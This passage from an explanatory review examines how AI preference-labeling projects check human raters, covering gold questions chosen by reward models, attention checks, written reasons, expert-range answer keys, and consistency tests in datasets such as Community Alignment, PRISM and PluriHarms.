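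The second version adds the rater's effort, θ, to the Bradley–Terry formula. If reply A's true score is d points higher than reply B's, the rater picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θd)). Full effort (θ = 1) gives the usual formula, and zero effort gives a coin flip. In between, the rater still responds to the difference in scores, but less strongly than at full effort.

The company pays every rater a base wage and mixes n gold questions into the work. It estimates each rater's effort as the level that would make their answers to the gold questions most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate clears a threshold. Raters know these terms in advance and choose the effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of working. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the company) sets the terms but can't see the effort of the agent (the rater).

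### Why extra gold questions help so slowly

The main theoretical result is that luck's effect on the bonus, measured by the variance of the payment, falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as the company increases the number of gold questions, n.

The decline would be much faster if raters never adjusted their effort. If a rater worked at a fixed level above the threshold, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck would shrink exponentially as gold questions were added. If that chance were 10% with 25 gold questions, it would be about 0.01% with 100.

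But a rater who is almost certain of the bonus can relax a little at hardly any risk. The more gold questions the company uses, the more precise its estimate becomes, and the closer to the threshold the rater can safely work. The rate follows in four steps:

1. The estimate's standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. Let x be the rater's safety margin above the threshold, counted in standard errors. A little more effort raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to √n × e^(−x²/2).
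3. The burden of that extra effort doesn't depend on n. The rater stops where burden and benefit balance, so e^(−x²/2) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The margin x therefore grows only as fast as √(log n).
4. The chance of failing with a margin of x is roughly proportional to e^(−x²/2) / x, which gives 1/√(n log n). Since nearly everyone passes, the variance of the payment shrinks at the same rate.

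1/√(n log n) is about 0.11 for 25 gold questions and 0.047 for 100. Using four times as many gold questions therefore cuts the variance by a factor of only 2.4. A 10% failure rate would fall to about 4% instead of 0.01%. Some raters who work as hard as the company wanted will still miss the bonus.

The company could instead pay raters in proportion to their average score on the gold questions. The variance would then fall in proportion to 1/n, so going from 25 questions to 100 would cut it by a factor of four. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a threshold lets the company control how much effort raters choose, which paying by average score does not guarantee.

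These rates apply when there are many gold questions and raters know how their effort affects their chances of passing. Real raters seldom know the pass mark or how many tests they face, so they can't reduce their effort so precisely. The result also depends on raters disliking risk. If they didn't mind gambling on their pay, a single gold question would be enough in theory. The exact rate is less certain than the general warning that a company can't assume raters will work as hard under a new test as they did before it.

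Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can exploit a small set. A different team, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, reached a similar range using a square-root rule.

### How the reward model picks the questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from the theory. The answers should be certain, because on an evenly divided question the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. The questions should also have the same format and distribution as the ordinary items. Otherwise raters could recognize the gold questions and make an effort only on those, since they are the ones that affect pay.

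Their algorithm starts with the unlabeled pairs that the company wants raters to judge. A reward model scores both replies in each pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted probability p̂ that people will prefer reply A. The certainty of the pair is

c = 2 × |p̂ − ½|

Certainty is 0 when the model predicts an even split and close to 1 when it predicts a strong preference for either reply. A gap of 0.4 points between the replies' reward scores gives a predicted preference of 60% and a certainty of 0.2, while a gap of 4 points gives 98% and 0.96. The company ranks the pairs by certainty and uses the top n as gold questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could then remove unsuitable pairs from this shortlist.

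This method could have helped OpenAI in 2019, when training changed the language model's style and made Scale's benchmarks recognizable. A reward model can rank each new batch quickly, so gold and ordinary items can both come from the latest version of the language model.

To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues compared the predictions of a reward model from the company Skywork with the recorded preferences in six datasets. On the most certain tenth of pairs, the predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences in most of the datasets. Agreement was lower on the most certain half and lowest on the full set of pairs. Two smaller reward models gave similar results.

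The six datasets include OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The paper describes all six as human preference data, but in one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the replies. The researchers also left out some of the hardest cases. They dropped ties from Chatbot Arena, and they dropped pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, if both replies were safe or both were unsafe. In the remaining PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, they counted the safe reply as the preferred one.

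Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy this high shows the selected pairs are unambiguous, since even a perfect model couldn't predict individual answers when people disagree. This is right for the set as a whole, but some pairs could still be contested. Average accuracy could be about 90% if people agreed 97% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest. A set of 50 gold questions could then include ten contested ones.

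### Certainty and agreement

A reward model's confidence can be a good guide to whether its choice matches the accepted one. *WildReward* (2026) tested this on a benchmark that designates the better reply in each pair. After the researchers fitted two adjustment parameters, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. They conclude that the gap between the two replies' scores is a reliable way to filter out uncertain predictions.

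But a model can predict the most common answer correctly without estimating how many people chose it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes an item for which 60% of people choose one label and 40% another. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because its prediction is correct. Anyone who read that confidence as a measure of agreement would miss the 40% who chose the other label.

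Reward models seem to make this mistake in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score gaps for pairs on which several annotators agreed and pairs on which they didn't, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. The finding concerns typical gaps, so the pairs ranked highest by gap may still be mostly clear-cut, but a company can't rely on the ranking alone to exclude contested pairs.

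Other evidence supports this. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between one reward model's scores and human scores was 0.25 on a set of 500 comparisons, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed the 25 that people disputed least. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested six models on 498 requests that five people had each rated for politeness. No model's stated confidence tracked how much the five people disagreed. This suggests that the problem persists in newer models, although stated confidence is not the same as a reward score.

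A company can measure disagreement directly by paying for a few more human labels. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used a dataset with two human labels per item, one under strict rules and one under lenient rules, and called an item clear if the labels matched. The researchers chose not to measure ambiguity with a model because they wanted the measure to be independent of the AI judges they were testing. A company could check candidate gold questions the same way.

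### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues tried their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF in random order and chose the safer reply in each. Participants earned £1, plus £0.50 for answering the attention checks correctly. The researchers stated in the task description that the checks looked similar to the other questions.

Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. In one, a user wanted to harvest endangered species cheaply while avoiding legal attention. In the other, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad through social media. One reply to the second user advised against revenge and suggested talking to friends or a therapist, while the other recommended hurtful comments.

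Half of the raters saw these pairs unchanged, as natural gold. The other 45 saw them as instructed items, where the user's message ended with an instruction to select a particular response. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs between raters who got both gold questions right and those who missed at least one.

| Type of gold | Raters in total | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
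|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 45 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 45 | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that natural gold is better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, because answering a natural gold question requires comparing the replies, while answering an instructed item only requires noticing a sentence. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, one annotator passed the instructed items but hardly agreed with the others about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. The researchers excluded this person, but they could not tell from the instructed items whether the annotator was careless or held a different view. Including a few comments that almost everyone reads the same way might have helped them tell.

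However, the Prolific numbers are weak evidence for the conclusion, and the paper reports no significance test. The two gaps differ by 4.1 percentage points, less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 raters per group, the margin of error on that difference is at least ten points, regardless of how many raters passed or failed. The 11.1-point gap for natural gold is more convincing if the raters split fairly evenly between passing and failing. If only seven failed, its margin of error would be about as large as the gap.

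Two gold questions are also far fewer than the researchers recommend. A rater who guesses at random has a 25% chance of passing both. A good rater who gets 92% of such questions right has a 15% chance of missing at least one and losing the bonus. The raters who failed natural gold still got 81% of the other questions right, so most of them can't have been clicking at random.

The instructed items may also have been at a disadvantage because careful raters could fail them. Liu and colleagues assigned the instructed answers at random, so raters were sometimes instructed to choose the harmful reply. In the published version of the question about the ex, they had to select the reply that recommended hurtful comments, although the task was to choose the safer one. The instruction was also part of the user's message, so a careful rater might have thought the user wrote it. Any careful raters who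 failed would have raised the failing group's average accuracy and made the gap smaller.

### What the other seven questions measured

To measure quality, Liu and colleagues used seven pairs for which a reward model gave a probability above 0.9 to the reply that the dataset's annotators had preferred. This was reasonable, because they needed reliable answers to score the raters. But natural gold was therefore predicting performance on more questions of the same kind. The experiment included no contested pairs, so it did not test the carry-over assumption.

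Some of the seven were still debatable. One user asked about workarounds to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The first reply said no legal workarounds exist, and the second mentioned works in the public domain and fair dealing. The second is arguably more accurate, since anyone may use public-domain works for free, and a careful rater could find nothing unsafe in it. Another user wanted to shame a political opponent during a debate, and both replies explained how. A rater who disagreed with the answer key on these two pairs and matched it on the other five would score 71%, well below the average for raters who failed the gold questions.

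The gold pairs may also have been too easy. A second reward model gave the preferred reply a probability above 0.9999 in both. If that figure is accurate, then under the second version of the effort model, a rater working at half effort would still answer correctly 99% of the time. A rater at quarter effort would answer each question correctly 91% of the time and pass both 83% of the time. A pair on which 95% of attentive raters agree would be more useful, because the rater at quarter effort would get it right only 68% of the time.

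Under the first version of the effort model, the opposite choice is better, because a rater who skips an item does no better on an obvious one than on a subtle one. The best choice of gold questions therefore depends on whether careless raters skip some items or skim all of them. Skimming is often enough to spot advice on smuggling weapons, the subject of another pair in the experiment.

### When most of the work is contested

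Liu and colleagues give three examples of pairs they consider too uncertain to serve as gold questions. The users asked for the history of the bed, tips for attending a seminar, and advice on choosing technology for a device to help an elderly person. Both replies to each request were reasonable. These ordinary requests are probably more typical of general preference work than a question about harvesting endangered species.

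For a job made up of such requests, the two criteria conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 items are contested, ten are ordinary clear-cut items and ten are clear-cut gold questions. A rater who reads carefully only when one reply looks plainly wrong or dangerous at a glance, and labels the other 80 items at random, will still get nearly all the gold questions right. Under the bonus scheme this is a sensible choice, because effort on the contested items can't affect the rater's pay.

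The trick would save much less work if only ten of the 100 items were contested, since the rater would have to study the other 90. Clear-cut gold questions are therefore a better check on jobs where disagreement is rare.

The algorithm makes the conflict worse by taking the most certain pairs. These are by definition unusual, while the theory assumes that gold questions follow the same distribution as ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues say that the selected pairs resemble the rest because they come from the same dataset, but the resemblance they share is one of format. The difference may be hard to see in a safety dataset, where every user is asking for something risky. In a mixed dataset, the most certain pairs might be mostly dangerous requests with one compliant reply and one refusal.

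A gold set like that would also have the imbalance that Le and colleagues warned about in 2010. In both Prolific gold pairs, the safer reply is the one that discourages the user, so a rater who always picked the more discouraging reply would pass.

One compromise would be to rank pairs within each type of request and take a few from each, so that some gold questions involve summaries or everyday advice. The answers to these questions would be less certain, and experts would have to check more of them. Another would be to take an ordinary-looking request with two good replies and alter one reply to make it clearly worse, as in programmatic gold.

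Safety work contains contested items too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* gives examples of replies in two safety datasets that AI annotators disagreed about. Some replies declined to give an answer but explained how to find it. Others responded to unsafe requests framed as hypothetical, or gave factual information about sexual behavior. A company that uses only obvious violations as gold questions will not test how raters apply its policy to such cases.

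### An answer key from a model

When a company uses the algorithm on unlabeled data, the reward model determines both the gold questions and their answers, so raters pass by agreeing with the model. This does no harm where the model and careful people agree, but otherwise raters must repeat the model's mistakes to pass. Anthropic's early reward model scored a polished answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The algorithm selects pairs with large score gaps, so it could have made that pair a gold question, and a rater who checked the facts would have failed.

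The model may also have learned from raters who passed an earlier test. In the example of sixty raters against forty, a reward model trained after screening with contested gold scored the majority's reply 2.9 points higher. The algorithm would convert this lead into a predicted preference of 95%, rather than 60%, and a certainty of 0.9. If the company used such pairs as gold for its next group of raters, it would remove the minority again, and the new labels would appear to confirm the model's certainty.

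Having experts review the shortlist would catch many of these errors, unless the experts all shared the majority's values. It also matters which items they review. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of online posts labeled for signs of mental health crises, had a psychologist recheck 131 of its 600 test posts because the human labels differed from the output of GPT and Claude models. The psychologist decided the final labels for these posts. But if the annotators and the models had made the same mistake on a post, the psychologist would not have rechecked it. Having the psychologist also recheck a random sample of the other 469 posts would have given an estimate of how often that happened.

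A model-written key also favors raters who let a chatbot do their work. Schmidtová and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can pass checks that many people fail. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that existing methods of detecting AI use are often unsuitable for multiple-choice labels. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, therefore put three instructed items in each bundle of 30 posts and excluded participants who failed two of them. It also prohibited AI use, blocked known browser-based agents and flagged participants who copied text. Its researchers accept that no protocol can rule out AI use.

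### Other sets limited to plain cases

Researchers also remove unclear items from their answer keys when they test AI models rather than raters. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether chatbots know when to ignore a user's stored preferences, such as a liking for jokes when the chatbot is writing to a tax agent. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited the situation, and the team dropped the 5.7% of candidate cases on which the three disagreed.

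The figure is low partly because Yoon and colleagues had already cut the situations from 49 to 39. They dropped a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, for example, because the right tone depends on the relationship. They explain that borderline cases would make a model's errors harder to interpret. They also acknowledge that the benchmark may not fully capture informal situations, where people's judgments often depend on culture.

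*CRADLE Bench* handled unclear cases differently. Its annotators were told to be cautious and assign a crisis label only when a post contained clear indicators, so ambiguous posts stayed in the set without one. This rule is defensible for a benchmark, but if a requester used such a post as gold, a rater who flagged a possible crisis would be marked wrong.

The best argument for limiting gold questions to clear-cut items is that few honest raters are wrongly penalized, because they nearly always pass these items but often fail contested ones. When raters can lose pay for failing, a requester has good reason to accept a test that misses some careless raters. Liu and colleagues' scheme is also relatively gentle, since raters who failed lost a bonus but kept their base pay.

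A requester can still study harder items without penalizing raters for their answers. For *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) asked trained in-house raters to score replies from nine AI models on qualities such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Their attention checks were other replies, altered to deserve low scores on particular qualities. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks and had other people redo the work.

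Separately, a more experienced team scored a random sample of 210 replies. The ordinary raters matched this team's scores 91% of the time on average, but Krippendorff's alpha among the raters averaged only 0.28. The two figures are compatible because most replies were good. A rater who gave high scores without reading would often match the experts, but such matches raise alpha very little. The altered replies could catch such a rater because passing required a low score. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used the random sample to report data quality and only the altered replies to decide which raters to remove.

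## The Community Alignment dataset, 2025: checking attention while keeping disagreement

Researchers who want to record disagreement have to keep contested items in their dataset, but they can still test raters on clear-cut ones. Meta did this for Community Alignment, a public collection of preference labels from five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes how the company built the dataset and checked the raters. None of the checks compared a rater's choice on a contested item with an expert's choice or the majority's.

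### Responses that differ in values

The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and picked their favorite of four responses to each. Three responses expressed opposing values or a balance between them. For a request about redecorating a living room, for example, one response emphasized personal style and another durability. The fourth was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. If a requester had used the default as the answer key, the average Indian participant would have scored far lower than the average American, probably for reasons unrelated to how carefully they answered.

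Llama and other leading models also offered little variety. When the researchers sampled four responses from one model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained nothing that expressed traditional values, or nothing that put economic and physical security first. Raters can't choose a response they never see, so for Community Alignment the researchers instructed Llama to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. In one example, a user who is procrastinating asks to chat. One response offers to break the avoided task into smaller steps, another recommends self-care, and a third suggests forgetting about productivity for now.

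The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so anyone using the data can see how opinion divides on the same responses. The task was descriptive, and raters had instructions to ignore what the company might value.

### Attention tests in the training phase

Each rater first completed ten training tasks. In this phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. For instance, a request for a high school science essay came with an essay, a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed at least two tests.

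This test is fair to people with different values because both religious and secular raters will pick the essay. The instructions did ask for personal preferences, so a rater who enjoyed the joke could defend choosing it, but few people would choose it more than once. Like other attention checks, the test is easy to recognize, because the responses in an ordinary item are normally all on topic. A rater can also pass by glancing at the first line of each response.

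The two-failure rule was also lenient. With ten tasks per rater and a test rate of 9.4%, each rater saw about one test on average. Someone clicking at random would fail a four-way test 75% of the time, but a rater who saw only one test couldn't reach two failures. Unless some raters got several tests, the rule would have removed few people.

The researchers also set a standard for "queues", groups of 500 raters from one country and language. A queue could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests. A group score can help researchers spot a problem that affects everyone, such as a confusing translation, without blaming individuals. It is less useful for finding careless raters. If careful raters pass every test and random clickers pass a quarter of them, a queue with 100 clickers would still reach 85%.

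### Written reasons

During training, raters also had to explain their choice at every turn of a conversation. Internal auditors and the labeling vendor's managers graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. A queue could advance only if at least 85% were medium or high. The paper says raters had to give detailed reasoning, but it does not define the three grades. If this was a single sample across all queues, fewer than a third of raters may have had any conversation reviewed.

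In the collection phase, the researchers asked for explanations on 28% of annotations and audited them in a similar way. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the share of comparisons with explanations at 44%, possibly because that figure includes a second wave of collection.) They removed raters who gave two or more low-quality explanations, copied and pasted text, or seemed to be using AI.

The main advantage of written reasons is that they need no answer key. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One rater prefers a response that mentions faith because prayer helped after a parent's death. Another prefers a secular response because religious comfort from a chatbot feels presumptuous. An auditor can accept both explanations. However, an explanation may only show that the rater read the chosen response, so a reason that compares it with the alternatives is better evidence. Auditors may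 also be harsher on reasons they find strange or disagree with, in which case their own values would again affect the test.

Writing explanations also takes time. At a rate of 28%, the whole dataset would have about 65,000 explanations. If each took two minutes, they would add nearly 2,200 hours of work. At the project's pay rates of $28 to $90 an hour, that would cost between $60,000 and $195,000, excluding the cost of reading them.

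Requiring written explanations favors fluent writers, especially in this dataset, because all raters had to write in English so that the vendor's managers could audit their explanations. An Italian rater might understand four Italian responses and still struggle to explain the choice in English. The researchers acknowledge that requiring English may have made it harder to recruit people with less education. Half of the French raters had at least some graduate education.

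AI makes the check easier to defeat. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labeled nearly 26,000 German TikTok comments and gave short reasons for its answers, for a total of $28. A rater could click at random and have a chatbot justify the choice. Screening for AI-written text is an imperfect fix, because it might also flag a Brazilian rater who used a chatbot only to translate an honest explanation.

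### Whom the checks removed

Meta's researchers removed more than 350 raters, roughly one in ten, for failing multiple checks. They say they mainly tried to improve quality by giving raters more guidance. The paper does not compare the raters they removed with those who stayed, so we don't know whether the two groups differed in nationality, education or values.

The removals probably had a limited effect on the overall mix of opinion. If the raters' values had originally split 60 to 40, and all 350 removed raters had belonged to the minority, its share would have fallen only from 40% to about 34%. A small group could still have lost many of its members, however. Contested gold questions can do far more damage, since in the earlier example they removed nearly the whole minority. Comparing removal rates in the American queues with those elsewhere would help show whether the English requirement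 mattered.

### Accepting a range of expert ratings

A requester can also allow for disagreement in the answer key. To report how accurate their raters' scores were, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three experts score each reply in a sample. They counted any rating between the experts' lowest and highest scores as accurate.

If the three experts rate a reply's helpfulness as 4, 5 and 6 on the study's seven-point scale, a rater who gives any of those scores counts as accurate. If all three experts give 6, only 6 counts as accurate. The key therefore accepts more scores when the experts disagree, and nobody has to decide beforehand which items are contested.

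The table shows how this could work if, for every reply, a quarter of careful people would give 4, half would give 5 and a quarter would give 6. The experts come from the same population.

| Answer key | Careful rater is accurate | Rater choosing 1 to 7 at random | Rater who always gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's rating | 38% | 14% | 50% |
| Range of three experts | 77% | 30% | 97% |
| Range of nine experts | 96% | 41% | Almost 100% |

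With three experts instead of one, careful raters count as accurate about twice as often, but someone who gives every reply a 5 without reading it does even better. Adding experts makes the key more lenient because each new opinion can widen the accepted range but never narrow it.

Real replies vary more in quality than this, but a similar problem appears in the study. On conciseness, 95% of ratings fell within the experts' range, but the correlation between the raters' average scores and the experts' was 0.12. On helpfulness, fewer ratings fell within the range (84%), but the correlation was higher, at 0.56. The 95% is poor evidence that raters could tell a concise reply from a rambling one. The low correlation doesn't prove they were careless, though, because most replies were concise and this lack of variety lowers the correlation.

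A range can also include ratings that no expert would defend. If one expert gives 2 and the others give 6, a score of 4 counts as accurate, even though every expert thought the reply was clearly good or clearly bad. The method doesn't help with a simple choice between two replies, because both answers count as correct whenever the experts split.

### A rater who passed the checks but disagreed

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* combined attention checks with a filter for agreement. Eight people took a qualification test in which they judged whether each of 50 TikTok comments referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded one person for failing the attention checks. They also excluded the rater mentioned earlier, who passed the checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 on the second question. Payment did not depend on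 approval, so this rater probably lost only the later work, worth £36.

There were good reasons to exclude this rater. The task had written guidelines, which counted hostility, stereotypes and calls for deportation as negative portrayals, so an answer could be wrong. Each of the 3,800 comments in the training set also had only one rater. If this person had stayed and the seven raters had split the work equally, this person alone would have decided about 540 labels. The six remaining raters agreed with each other much better in the next round, with individual average kappas of 0.37 to 0.58.

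But 50 comments are a small sample. If about a quarter of them were negative, the margin of error on the kappa for one pair of raters would be roughly ±0.35. Averaging over several pairs reduces this only partly, because every pair includes the same 50 answers from the excluded rater.

The remaining raters also disagreed substantially. In the main round, kappa for one pair was just 0.22. One rater labeled 37% of comments anti-immigrant, compared with 16% to 29% for the others. On comments about welfare and economic competition, that rater's rate was about 40 percentage points above the others' average. The researchers treated this pattern as normal for a subjective task. The excluded rater may have had a similar but stronger difference of opinion. The researchers did not screen raters by political orientation and acknowledge this as a limitation.

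An earlier pilot gives some reason to doubt the exclusion. Ten other raters had used the same guidelines to answer a single question about whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their overall kappa was 0.175. The researchers concluded that the question was at fault and split it in two, but when a single rater later disagreed with the others, they removed that rater.

On balance, the exclusion was defensible for the training set, where no other person's answer would offset an unusual reading. It is harder to justify for the evaluation set, where three or six people judged each comment. The researchers used the spread of those answers to test whether their results held after accounting for human disagreement. Removing a dissenter beforehand could make that disagreement look smaller than it was.

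As with the raters Google removed from DICES, answers to clear-cut comments could have helped settle the matter. In the next round, all six remaining raters agreed that it was negative to claim that most people who "immigrate" don't work, but they split four to two on a comment that the AfD, a far-right party, is against "criminal Ukrainians". Only disagreement about the first kind of comment would have been a strong reason to exclude a rater. Asking the rater to explain a few answers, as Meta did, would have taken only minutes.

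### How often papers describe their checks

Readers can debate this exclusion because the researchers reported it, but most papers provide less information. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers. They found some description of quality control, such as attention checks, gold questions, repeated questions or the removal of poor raters, for 28.1% of tasks in 2018 to 2021 and 23.9% in 2022 to 2025.

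Crowdsourcing, where these checks are most common, fell from 46.7% to 25.0% of tasks over the same periods, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became less careful. Among papers with crowd raters, 72% of those on subjective and social language described quality control, compared with 62.5% of the others. Papers reported their procedures less fully when people evaluated a model's output than when they built a dataset.

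These rates are approximate. When two people read the same paper, they agreed only 66% of the time on whether it described quality control (alpha = 0.19). The AI model matched the final human decision 86% of the time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also caution that papers may leave out checks their researchers carried out. They selected papers that mentioned human labeling in the title or abstract, so reporting may be worse in the field as a whole.

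The survey also recorded how researchers turned conflicting answers into final labels. Papers described taking a majority vote for 336 tasks and keeping the full distribution of answers for only 14. For about three-quarters of tasks, they described no method of resolving disagreement.

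## PRISM and PluriHarms, 2026: checking raters against themselves

A requester can use repeated items to look for careless raters on contested questions without deciding which answer is right. In the earlier example of sixty raters against forty, where each rater follows their own values 95% of the time, a rater in either group has a 90.5% chance (0.95² + 0.05²) of making the same choice twice on a contested pair. If raters must repeat their choice on at least seven of ten pairs to pass, 99% of each group would pass, compared with 17% of raters who choose at random. An answer key based on the majority view would have removed nearly all of the forty.

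*ARTICLE* (2024) argues for checking raters' self-consistency because this keeps people whose views are unusual but steady. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the method as using raters as their own experts, and in their analysis it has a statistical advantage over checks by outside experts.

But some careful raters are undecided. A rater who picks the reply they slightly prefer 60% of the time will repeat a choice 52% of the time, and would pass the same test 21% of the time, hardly more often than someone flipping a coin. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Position* whether such answers are preferences at all.

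### Four kinds of answer and four tests

The question comes from survey research. Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues think some preference labels arise the same way, and they sort labels into four categories.

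| Category | What lies behind the answer | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion ("non-attitude") | The task required an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot ("constructed preference") | Whatever stood out at that moment | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement fault | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the scale | Fix the task or screen raters |
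| Genuine preference | The rater's values or tastes, which may still be unsettled | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A requester can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the replies, or compare a rater's answers to different items about the same value. For two-way choices, the score on the first three tests is the share of items on which the rater gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, the requester might count scores within 15 points of each other as the same.

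Ghafouri and colleagues treat answers that change over time as a sign that a rater has no opinion, and answers that change with the wording as a sign that the rater formed an opinion on the spot. They admit that both can produce identical behavior, so the tests are much better at measuring inconsistency than at identifying its cause.

The tests also miss raters who consistently misread what they are asked to judge. If the requester wants emotionally supportive replies, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or testing whether items work differently across groups.

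### Searching for near-repeats

They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets that had no planned repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own messages and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

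For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to score 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). An AI model had written variants of existing risky requests at eleven levels of harm. The researchers chose mostly from the middle levels, where they expected people to disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

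| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. Nearly all of the other 71 had the same prompt but different replies, which may have deserved different scores.

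The PRISM median of 56.4% probably comes from a larger pool. An appendix reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain where the extra pairs came from. PRISM participants rated up to four replies to each opening message and two to each later one, and pairing the replies to each message would give up to about 67,000 comparisons. The larger pool may therefore consist mainly of alternative replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

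The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent, but in the other four, one request was meant to be more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, raters scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher in 106 cases. These answers match the expected difference but are included in the 240 inconsistent ones. Counting them as consistent would lower the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

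The appendix also tests a stricter definition, which counts a pair as inconsistent only if its gap is at least twice the standard deviation of that rater's gaps. Under this definition, 21% of pairs in a wide PRISM pool and 15% in a wide PluriHarms pool are still inconsistent. The definition accounts for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't address whether the two items in a pair deserved the same score.

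### Identical replies with different scores

The strongest cases are 44 PRISM pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. The scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each pair and assigned it to a category.

They attributed 25 cases (57%) to the rater having no real opinion. In one, a rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly response to "Hello". Another 14 (32%) looked like opinions formed on the spot. One rater gave 87 and 54 to an answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model that was noncommittal and could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases (9%) were measurement faults, including scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. They called the last case a genuine but unsettled preference, because the rater gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

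All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into the first category, as did seven of the eight factual cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the pattern partly follows from their method. They also examined only inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases don't show how often raters gave identical replies similar scores.

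Some of these repeats may not have come from separate occasions either. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Several of the 44 prompts seem to come from the middle of a conversation, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," which few people would type twice word for word. A rater who saw identical replies side by side may have assumed that two sliders called for two different scores.

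If a requester used the greeting as a repeated item, a rater could fail the check because there was nothing to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving content like this out of preference datasets, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms uses three equivalent pairs to test whether wording changes a rater's judgment. On these pairs, 70.8% of the rating differences were at most 15 points, 12.5% were between 16 and 30, and 16.7% were larger.

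| Subject of the pair | Average harm scores | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

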